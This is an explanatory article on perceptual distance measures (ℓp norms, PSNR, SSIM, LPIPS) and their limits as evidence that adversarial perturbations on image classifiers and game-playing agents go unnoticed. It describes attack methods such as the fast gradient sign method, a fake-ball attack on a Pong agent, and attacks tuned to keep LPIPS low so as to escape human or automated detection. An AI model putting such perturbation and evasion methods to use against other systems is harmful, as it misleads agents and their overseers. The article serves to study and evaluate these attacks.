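# Perceptual distance as a measure of how visible an input perturbation is, and what it misses in attacks on agents

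## What does it mean to call a perturbation small, and who is supposed not to notice it?

A perceptual distance is a computed number meant to track how different two inputs, usually images, look to people. Researchers often report it in work on adversarial perturbations. A perturbation is any change to an input before it reaches a model, and it is adversarial if someone computed it to make a particular model fail. Researchers treat a small distance between the original and altered inputs as evidence that the change is hard to see, and often also that the attack as a whole would go unnoticed.

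### From image classifiers to agents

The problem was discovered in image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that "a certain hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network mislabel an image. They found it by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures.

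A much faster recipe followed from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method works out, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, x the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the error that training tries to reduce. In the paper's best-known demonstration, on a photograph of a panda, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the network's label. On the scale the network used, that is the size of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

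Such small steps work because their effects add up across many inputs. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum moves by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the sum moves by 0.1 for a hundred inputs and by 100 for a hundred thousand. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a related result for convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) with random weights. Under mild assumptions, one step along the gradient very probably flips the network's decision, and the step's length is on the order of the image's length divided by the square root of the number of input values. For an image of 10,000 values, that is about a hundredth of the image's length, ignoring constant factors.

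Unlike a classifier, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. In the Atari game Pong, for example, an agent controls one of two paddles that hit a ball back and forth. The observation is the picture on the screen. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, here moving the paddle up or down. The reward is the points won and lost, and the return is the total reward over an episode, which is one full game. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) measures the return in Pong as the agent's score relative to the computer opponent's.

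*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who changes what the agent observes but not the game itself. At each time step, the attacker takes the true state of the game and gives the agent an altered version. The agent picks an action that suits the altered version, and the game then moves on from the true state. The attacker aims to make the agent's return as low as possible. A classifier fails as soon as it gives a wrong label, whereas an agent's wrong move may do no harm, or may lose the point several steps later.

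*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to attack trained agents in this way. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for such attacks, credits it with the first systematic demonstration. The 2017 paper applied the fast gradient sign method to the input of policies trained on four Atari games with three algorithms. The input was the last four frames, in greyscale at 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the return by half or more.

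We can tell that this change of 0.001 is invisible without a human study, because ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, and rounding to the nearest step restores the original picture exactly. Ordinary screens can't display the change for the same reason. The attacker must therefore alter the numbers after the image has been converted into the network's input, which is a strong assumption about access. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that changes a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. This version lowered the agent's return more than the others did at the same ε.

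### Measuring the size of a change

Both versions were "small" by some measure. The usual measures are the ℓp norms, which start from the list v of all the changes in pixel values and reduce it to one number:

‖v‖ₚ = (Σ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in widest use:

- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ, whatever the size of the difference. (The formula does not cover this case.)
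- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares and take the root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

The budget, also written ε, is the largest perturbation that an attack may use under a stated norm.

A 4 × 4 pixel greyscale image is enough to show how the three differ. Black is 0, white is 1, and the image is black except for a white vertical line in the second column.

| Change to the image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
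|---|---|---|---|
| Every black pixel 8/255 brighter, every white pixel 8/255 darker | 16 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| One black pixel turned mid-grey | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The white line moved one pixel to the right | 8 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

Moving the line turns four white pixels black and four black pixels white. Each of these eight pixels changes by 1, the maximum possible, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of √8 and a largest change of 1.

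Computers store each brightness value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range from black to white. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to each pixel's red, green and blue values.

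This budget has become a convention. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (two collections of 32 × 32 colour pictures) and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It also includes a CIFAR-10 track with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR picture, that budget changes each value by little more than 2/255, and Bunzel accordingly treats it as a weaker threat than the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, even though 0.5 is the larger number. Interpreting a budget therefore requires knowing both the norm and the size of the image. Attacks within the conventional budget still succeed against defended models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, but 75.28% under attack at 8/255.

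A change that keeps to the convention can still be visible. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a user study in which volunteers picked out the altered face photograph about 61% of the time at 8/255 and 88% at 16/255. Sun and colleagues show a driving-simulator frame in which an attack at 15/255 left obvious noise.

The moved line shows a deeper fault in ℓp norms, which can be large for a change that is hard to see. In a 4 × 4 image one pixel is a quarter of the width, and anybody would see the move. In an 84 × 84 Atari frame it is about 1% of the width, and few people would. Yet the ℓ∞ norm is still 1, and the ℓ2 norm, with 168 pixels flipped, is about 13. Changing every pixel of the same frame by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 2.6. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example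 Research*, make the same point about ordinary images, where a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any ℓp norm. Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, judged small rotations and shifts inconspicuous enough to use as attacks.

The norm can also understate how visible a change is. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while the norm stays small. Raising the budget to allow harmless shifts therefore also allows plainly visible damage.

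Carlini and Wagner had already conceded that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". Pixel norms are especially poorly suited to measuring natural transformations, which are everyday image changes, such as a brightness shift, a blur or a small rotation, chosen without access to the agent's network. To compare these with computed attacks, researchers turned to perceptual distances, chiefly SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, while LPIPS compares the activity that two images produce inside a neural network. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) used LPIPS to make this comparison for game-playing agents and called it "an effective approximation of human perception".

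### Who is looking

In psychology, the just noticeable difference (JND) is the standard term for the smallest change that a person reliably detects under stated viewing conditions. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) applied it to adversarial attacks in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Their participants started from an unaltered photograph, strengthened a perturbation one key press at a time, and stopped when the picture first looked different. The results can be used to test any proposed distance. If the distance matches human vision, all the just noticeable changes to one photograph should lie at the same distance from it, whatever kind of change they are.

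The viewing conditions matter as much as the threshold. Participants in that experiment could look at the original again at any time, and Sen and colleagues admit that a real inspector may not have the original.

A person who compares two images side by side, with time and a reason to look, is about the most demanding human observer. Someone who glances at a screen has nothing to compare it with, so they judge whether the picture looks odd rather than whether it has changed. If a game screen is slightly too bright, the first person would notice the difference, but the second probably wouldn't find it odd. Gilmer and colleagues call inputs that pass these two tests "indistinguishable" and "non-suspicious", and note that noticing a change also depends on how long people have and whether they are motivated to find one.

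An automated detector need not detect the same changes that either person would notice. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained a simple classifier on the frequency spectrum of images, which measures how much fine and coarse pattern each one contains. On CIFAR-10 it missed none of the pictures that AutoAttack, the standard test suite, had altered at 8/255. It missed 43% and 53% of those from two other attacks, which look for the smallest change that works. The detector had examples of each attack to learn from, which gave it an advantage. Gilmer and colleagues recall that many published detectors failed once an attacker took them into account. Even so, the result shows that a simple program can easily detect a change that many people overlook.

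Often no person inspects the input. Borji gives the example of a system that checks millions of faces, where having a person inspect each one would defeat the purpose of automation. Papers on attacks seldom say who, if anyone, is supposed to be looking. Tekgul and Marchal, for instance, keep the norm small to escape detection "either by specific anomaly detection mechanisms or via human observation", so they use one number for two very different observers.

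### From a low distance to a serious attack

When a paper offers a low perceptual distance as a sign of danger, the reasoning usually runs through four steps, most of them unstated:

1. The distance between the original and the perturbed input is low.
2. So a person comparing the two sees no difference.
3. So the attack would go unnoticed in use.
4. So the distance tells us how seriously to take the attack.

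Each step needs its own evidence, and computing the distance supplies it only for the first.

Only tests with human viewers can show that a perturbation with a low distance score is invisible. Researchers have often skipped these tests. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 measured attacks with pixel norms. About a fifth of those assumed without evidence that the norms fit human perception, and half used them because earlier papers had. Newer measures do not remove the need for human tests. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports both LPIPS and SSIM, but treats a better value as a sign of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility". That caution is justified, because in *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks on human viewers, people easily picked out images from attacks that their inventors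 had called imperceptible.

Whether an attack on an agent goes unnoticed depends on everything the observer has access to, which is more than one frame. Each frame may look flawless, but if the agent's paddle keeps missing the ball, anyone watching the score will know that something is wrong. Sun and colleagues also criticise earlier attacks for producing images that are inconsistent with what the agent observed a moment before, which a detector that stores earlier frames could pick up. Yet they support their own claim of stealth partly with LPIPS and SSIM values between single frames.

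In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues do grant that a less visible attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. This helps the attacker, but how much it helps depends on the harm the agent does in the meantime, which no comparison of two images measures.

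## How is a perceptual distance computed?

PSNR is the simplest of the common measures. SSIM and LPIPS came later, and their designers wanted them to follow human judgement more closely.

### PSNR

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one image from the other, square every difference, and average over all the pixels. The rest is a change of scale:

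PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is the largest value a pixel can have, which is 1 or 255 depending on the scale. The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the two images are more alike. If every pixel changes by 8/255, the PSNR is 30.1 dB. Doubling the change to 16/255 lowers it by 6 dB, to about 24 dB.

PSNR contains no information that the ℓ2 norm lacks. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) sets out the algebra. The mean squared error is the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation δ divided by the number of pixels n, so

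PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² · n / ‖δ‖₂²)

For images of a fixed size and pixel range, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, so an upper limit on the norm sets a lower limit on the PSNR. Because the original image doesn't affect the PSNR, the same noise has the same PSNR on a clear blue sky, where it is visible, as on gravel, where it may not be.

PSNR also has the faults of the ℓ2 norm. When a white line on a black 84 × 84 game frame moves by one pixel, the PSNR is 16.2 dB, far worse than the 30.1 dB for changing every pixel by 8/255. *Image Thresholding* (2026) attributes the mismatch with human vision to the formula treating all pixel differences equally, whatever structure they belong to. Blur causes the opposite error, since it can be obvious to a viewer and still produce a small ℓ2 norm.

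### SSIM

*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced SSIM on the assumption that human vision is highly adapted to picking out the structure of a scene. If so, a good measure should respond more to damaged structure than to raw differences in pixel values.

The calculation looks at the same small window in both images. In each window it takes the mean brightness μ and the standard deviation σ, which serves as a measure of contrast. It also takes the covariance σ₁₂, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, give the three parts as

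brightness: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure: s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

and SSIM for the window is the product l · c · s. The brightness and contrast parts have the same form. Leaving the constants aside, each is 2ab / (a² + b²), which equals 1 when a and b are equal and falls as their ratio moves away from 1. If b is twice a, the result is 0.8. The structure part is close to an ordinary correlation coefficient.

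The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly flat. The usual choices are C₁ = (0.01L)², C₂ = (0.03L)² and C₃ = C₂/2. With that last choice the contrast and structure parts merge, which gives the form that most papers print:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

For example, a strip of four pixels with the values 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 forms a soft edge between a darker and a lighter area. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.1. The table shows three ways to change every pixel by 0.1, with the strip treated as a single window and all pixels weighted equally.

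| Change | New values | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pixels brighter | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Dark pair darker, light pair brighter | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pixels alternately brighter and darker | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In the last row, the mean is still 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 0.141, and the covariance with the original is 0.01. The contrast part is then (2 · 0.1 · 0.141 + 0.0009) / (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.0009) = 0.94, and the structure part is (0.01 + 0.00045) / (0.0141 + 0.00045) = 0.72. All three changes have an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and a PSNR of 20 dB, but their SSIM values differ, with the even brightening closest to the original and the noise furthest from it.

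Because the brightness part depends on a ratio, the same brightness step lowers the score more in dark regions. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.98, but going from 0.1 to 0.2 gives 0.80. Venkataramanan and colleagues connect this to Weber's law, the finding that the just noticeable difference grows in proportion to the existing level. The formula exaggerates this effect near black. If a completely black window becomes brighter by 8/255, its SSIM drops to 0.09, and a shift of only 1/255 lowers it to 0.87. A game screen with a large black background can therefore score badly after a brightness shift that is hardly visible on a display.

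To score a whole image, the program slides the window across it and averages the results. A value of 1 means the images are identical, and negative values are possible but rare. Some papers report 1 − SSIM so that lower values mean more similar images. MS-SSIM, a common variant, compares contrast and structure at five resolutions, but brightness only at the coarsest.

The recommended way to compute SSIM is to shrink any image whose shorter side exceeds 256 pixels, then compare the images in windows of 11 × 11 pixels, giving the most weight to the pixels at the centre. Much of the software in use departs from this. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared a dozen implementations and found that they used windows of different sizes and shapes, treated the image's borders differently, and didn't all shrink the image first. A small difference between the SSIM values in two papers may therefore come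 from the software alone.

SSIM is no better than PSNR at handling movement. When the 4 × 4 image with a white line is treated as one window, moving the line by one pixel gives an SSIM of −0.33, while making every black pixel 8/255 brighter and every white pixel 8/255 darker gives 0.996. SSIM was designed to judge compressed and noisy pictures, where objects stay in place, but natural transformations include small shifts and rotations.

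### LPIPS, step by step

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* after noticing that the internal activity of networks trained to label photographs is useful for judging how alike two images look. Such a network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position, one for each channel. These numbers are called activations. A channel is the output of one learned filter, which might respond strongly to a vertical edge or a patch of red.

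The calculation has six steps:

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At every position, divide the list of channel values by its Euclidean length, so that each list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
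5. Average over all the positions in the layer.
6. Add up the layers.

As a formula:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ,ₕ𝓌 − ŷ⁰ₗ,ₕ𝓌) ‖₂²

Here x and x₀ are the two images, ŷ and ŷ⁰ are their normalised activations, and l is the layer index. Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l's grid, h and 𝓌 give a position on that grid, wₗ are the layer's weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. A distance of 0 means the network's activity is the same for both images, apart from its overall strength at each position. Higher values mean the activity is less alike.

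Suppose a layer has only two channels, and at one position the normalised lists are (0.6, 0.8) for the original image and (0.8, 0.6) for the altered one. The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, their squares are both 0.04, and the unweighted sum is 0.08. If the first channel has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, the sum is 0.04. If the layer has four positions and the other three have not changed, the unweighted average for the layer is 0.08 / 4 = 0.02. If a second layer contributes 0.05, the distance between the images is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

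The second step, normalisation, removes some differences. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have lengths 5 and 10, and both become (0.6, 0.8). A change that doubles all the activations at a position therefore adds nothing to the distance there.

Changing the contrast can have roughly this effect. Suppose the earlier four-pixel strip passes through two simple filters. One adds the two right-hand pixels and subtracts the two left-hand ones, and the other subtracts the first pixel from the last. The original strip gives (0.4, 0.2). Doubling the contrast gives (0.8, 0.4), which normalises to the same list, so the distance is 0, whereas SSIM was only 0.80. Brightening every pixel equally leaves the filter outputs at (0.4, 0.2), so the distance is again 0. The noisy version gives (0.4, 0), and its distance from the original is 0.21.

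In real networks, however, filters add a constant to the result and set negative outputs to zero, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so a contrast change rarely scales every channel by the same factor. The LPIPS distance can stay small under some contrast and brightness changes, but how small depends on the network and the picture.

Normalisation also enlarges faint signals. After normalisation, the lists (0.003, 0.004) and (0.004, 0.003) are 0.08 apart, the same as (3, 4) and (4, 3). In a flat region where all the activations are weak, a little noise can change the list's direction and add as much to the distance as a change to a strong edge.

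Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of images on which a network-based distance and SSIM gave conflicting results. The pairs that were close by SSIM but far apart by the network-based distance generally contained some blur. The network-based distance tended to penalise noise with similar neighbouring values less than SSIM did.

### The human judgements behind the weights

The word "learned" in the name LPIPS refers to the weights in the third step. To fit them, Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each judgement, a person saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two altered versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average.

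The alterations came from more than 400 procedures. Some were common operations, such as brightness and colour shifts, blur, noise, JPEG compression and small spatial warps, alone or in pairs. Others took the flawed outputs of neural networks trained to clean up or recolour images. A further test used the results of real programs for sharpening, enlarging and colouring pictures. None of the alterations was an adversarial perturbation.

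In the main version of LPIPS, training changes the channel weights but not the network that supplies the activations. For each set of three patches, the program computes the distance from the original to each of the two altered versions. A small extra network uses these distances to predict which version people chose, and training adjusts the weights to fit their answers as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the distance between two images. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, LPIPS has 1,152 channel weights across five layers, and about half of them ended up at zero.

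The training data thus consist entirely of choices between two alternatives. They show which of two changes looks larger, but not whether either is too small to see. Multiplying every LPIPS value by ten would not change any ranking, and no value, whether 0.01 or 0.1, was set as the point at which a difference becomes visible. Nor is 1 a natural upper limit, because two normalised lists at right angles to each other differ by 2, so five unweighted layers can add up to 10.

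A separate test did measure visibility. People saw an original patch for one second, a blank for a quarter of a second, and a second patch for one second, then said whether the two patches were the same. Zhang and colleagues used these 28,800 additional judgements to check the measure but not to fit it. They scored each measure by ranking the pairs from smallest distance to largest and seeing whether the pairs that people confused came first. This score depends only on the order, so again no particular value marks a threshold.

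On the closer-of-two task, a measure's score is the share of people who made the same choice as it did. Guessing scores 50%, and one person's choices agree with another's only 73.9% of the time on average. The ℓ2 norm scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, so SSIM had no advantage over plain pixel differences on this mixture of changes. AlexNet scored 68.9% with all channels weighted equally and 69.8% with weights learned from human judgements. Most of the gain over SSIM therefore came from using a trained network, not from the human judgements.

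A measure can agree well with these judgements without using a neural network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) introduces LASI, which predicts each pixel from 12 nearby values and compares the prediction rules that fit the two images. It needs no training data. On the same-or-different test with familiar alterations such as blur and noise, LASI scored 55.9 out of 100, compared with 51.9 for LPIPS with learned weights, 46.9 for LPIPS without them and 36.2 for MS-SSIM. On alterations made by neural networks, LPIPS scored higher, at 67.9 to LASI's 63.2. Two measures that work in very different ways can match people's judgements about equally well, which is a reason not to treat either as a model of how people see.

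### Choices that change the number

"LPIPS" is the name of a family of calculations. The same pair of images can get quite different values depending on several choices:

- **The backbone**, which is the network that supplies the activations. The official software, described in PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, uses AlexNet by default and offers two other classifiers, VGG and SqueezeNet. The three agree with people about equally often, but that concerns rankings and does not put them on the same scale.
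- **The weights.** The official software applies the learned weights unless the user switches them off, in which case all channels count equally. There are also two releases of the measure, 0.0 and 0.1, and the developers ask researchers to state which one they used.
- **The resolution.** A network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels. If someone enlarges an 84 × 84 game frame to 224 × 224, a line one pixel wide becomes nearly three pixels wide, and different filters respond to it. The human judgements all concerned patches of 64 × 64.
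- **The input format.** The official software expects colour images with values from −1 to 1. So does the version in Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* unless the user changes a setting. An image with values from 0 to 1 has half the expected contrast, yet the official software will still return a number for it. A greyscale game frame has to be copied into three colour channels first.
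- **The square.** The original formula adds up squared differences and stops there. Some researchers take the square root of the total.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, show how much this matters. They designed attacks that search for a harmful image within a set LPIPS distance of the original, so they needed a budget in LPIPS units. Their version leaves out the learned weights and takes the square root:

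d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a list of all the normalised activations, with each layer's values divided by the square root of its number of positions. Squaring this distance gives the original formula with every weight equal to 1. The two-channel example comes to 0.28 without squaring, compared with 0.08 in the squared form.

Laidlaw and colleagues used budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which are about 0.06, 0.25 and 1 when squared. An LPIPS of 0.3 in another paper is therefore not necessarily within their middle budget of 0.5. If that paper used the squared form with equal weights and the same backbone, the change lies outside the budget, because 0.3 is more than 0.25. If it used the learned weights, as the official software does by default, no simple conversion exists, and the only way to compare is to recompute the distance from the images.

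In the same study, the distance depended on the backbone. Distances from AlexNet were about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, a later and deeper classifier, so Laidlaw and colleagues halved the budget from 0.5 to 0.25 when they measured distance with the ResNet-50 they were attacking. Another drawback of measuring with the attacked network is that distances for different models are on different scales. For comparisons between models, they used AlexNet throughout, partly because it had matched human answers best in their tests.

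### Other measures and current practice

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also uses network activations, but compares summary statistics of each channel over the whole image, in the style of SSIM. The distance between two patches of the same lawn can therefore be small even though their pixels don't match. DreamSim, from 2023, combines several large vision networks and tunes them to match human choices between computer-generated pictures. It measures similarity in layout, pose and content, so it is a poor guide to whether someone would notice faint noise.

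CIEDE2000 is an international standard formula for the difference between two colours. It corrects for people being more sensitive to some colour differences than to others. Applied pixel by pixel, it measures a change of tint but does not account for shapes or edges.

The older measures are still used. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks on computer vision, lists PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID as the usual ways to measure how hard a perturbation is to see. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of two collections of images, so it gives no value for a single pair. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) compares methods for hiding an identifying signal in a picture, and adjusts every signal to a PSNR of 42 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2/255 per pixel. The paper mentions LPIPS as an alternative but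 keeps PSNR, because the signals must all have the same strength for a fair comparison of how detectable they are.

Other papers now report many measures at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports nine for attacks on 1,000 photographs. Six, including PSNR, MS-SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, compare each altered image with its original. FID compares the set of altered images with the set of originals. The other two, NIQE and CLIP-IQA, rate the altered image alone, as an observer without the original would have to. The paper also states that it computes LPIPS with AlexNet, on images of 224 × 224 pixels with values from −1 to 1.

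The nine measures do not always agree. All the attacks in the comparison had the same ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, yet the average LPIPS of the seven standard attacks ranged from 0.155 to 0.343. The MDCSMEF attack had a better LPIPS (0.214 against 0.289) but a worse DISTS (0.236 against 0.215) than MI-FGSM, a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes many small steps. The OPS attack had nearly twice the LPIPS of PGD, the plainest attack in the set, but its images scored as more natural on NIQE. A researcher who reported only one of these measures could make either attack in each pair look less visible.

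Optimizing an image against any of these measures can also exploit the measure's failures. Severo and colleagues ran a contest in which a program holds one measure steady and alters an image to make another as large or as small as possible. LPIPS and LASI each exposed failures in the other. An attacker can similarly search for an image that has a low LPIPS but is still visibly different. An LPIPS value is therefore weaker evidence when the attack was designed to keep LPIPS low, as the attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues were, than when the researchers computed it only afterwards.

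## Does a low distance mean that people cannot see the change?

Across many pictures, perturbations with a lower LPIPS distance are usually harder to see. The distance is a much less reliable guide to visibility for a single picture, and even less reliable when an attacker has optimized the perturbation to keep the distance low.

### Evidence that LPIPS tracks visibility

The strongest support comes from an experiment that Laidlaw and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They reused the same-or-different test that Zhang and colleagues had used to check LPIPS. People again saw each picture for one second, but this time the pictures were whole photographs before and after an attack. Laidlaw and colleagues define an attack's perceptibility as the share of "different" answers.

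The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, five per pair. They also mixed in pairs of identical pictures, and people wrongly called 4.1% of those different.

The altered pictures came from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Two of the attacks, PPGD (perceptual projected gradient descent) and LPA (the Lagrangian perceptual attack), can make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance within a budget of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The other five each make one kind of change. The table gives the perceptibility at each strength.

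| Attack | What it changes | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Every value, by up to 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 | Pixel values, within a Euclidean length | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | Fine and coarse patterns | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | Colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | Anything, within an LPIPS budget | 7% | 9% | 25% |
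| LPA | Anything, within an LPIPS budget | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For every attack at every strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the perceptibility with the mean LPIPS distance between the original and altered pictures. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS with AlexNet, in the version without learned weights (1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line). The correlation was almost as strong with a trained ResNet-50, and even an untrained network gave a stronger one than the ℓ2 norm.

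The result is more convincing because the attacks differ so much. Recolouring a photograph and slightly warping it change the pixels in very different ways, so the ℓp norms put them at very different distances even when people notice them about equally often. LPIPS gave them similar distances. PPGD and LPA made the test harder for LPIPS because both search for harmful pictures that are close to the original by that measure. If they had found many changes that were obvious to people but tiny in LPIPS, the correlation would have been lower.

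The choice of strengths made the test easier, however. Each attack's strongest setting is four times its weakest, so visibility rises along every row of the table. Any measure that grows with the size of a perturbation also rises along each row.

### From an average to a single picture

We can infer little about one picture from a correlation between averages. Suppose an attack alters 100 photographs, each ending up at an LPIPS of 0.2, and viewers answer "different" 10% of the time. One viewer in ten may have noticed the change in each photograph, or every viewer may have noticed it in ten photographs with clear skies and nobody in the other ninety. Both cases produce the same point on the graph. In the second case, the distance can't be used to identify the ten photographs in which viewers noticed the change, because it is the same for all 100.

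Five answers per pair are too few to tell these cases apart for each picture. If a fifth of all viewers would notice a change, the chance that none of five viewers notices it is 0.8⁵, or about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge in their definitions that the distance at which a change becomes visible may depend on the picture.

Even average visibility can differ widely between attacks with the same LPIPS budget. With a budget of 0.5, people noticed PPGD in 9% of pairs and LPA in 27%. When PPGD's budget was 1, they noticed it in 25% of pairs, about as often as LPA at 0.5. A budget is only an upper limit, so the actual distances may have differed, and the gap does not necessarily contradict the correlation. But someone who knows only that an attack stayed within 0.5 cannot tell which of the two rates to expect.

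In these results, the share of people who notice the change rises gradually as the attacks get stronger, so any cut-off between visible and invisible is a choice about how many viewers may notice. Viewers also saw each picture for only one second, and they would probably notice more changes if they could switch back and forth between the two pictures.

### Different distances at the same visibility

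Sen and colleagues had participants strengthen each perturbation until they just noticed it. A distance that matches human vision should give about the same value at that point for every kind of change to the same photograph.

The researchers kept 42 of the 68 participants. In four of the 34 trials, the photograph suddenly became very noisy at the twentieth key press, and the researchers dropped anyone who stopped more than two presses away from that point in any of those four trials.

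The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 colour values from 0 to 255. Eight of the ten perturbations simply made the dark values in a chosen set one step lighter and the light ones one step darker with each key press. The set could be a single value, 288 values scattered or bunched together, a large square, or the whole picture. The other two perturbations came from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small steps and trims the perturbation back to its size limit after each one.

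The table compares pairs of perturbations at the point where the typical participant just noticed them.

| Measure | Photograph | Higher value | Lower value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm (the sum of all changes) | Panda | 1,068,581 (fast gradient sign method) | 8,928 (96 scattered pixels) | 120 |
| ℓ2 norm | Macaw | 4,402 (whole picture) | 1,049 (PGD) | 4.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm | Cat | 35 (box of 8 × 12 pixels) | 12 (box of 101 × 101 pixels) | 2.9 |
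| Distance in a deep network | Macaw | 13.6 (PGD) | 1.8 (288 scattered red values) | 7.6 |

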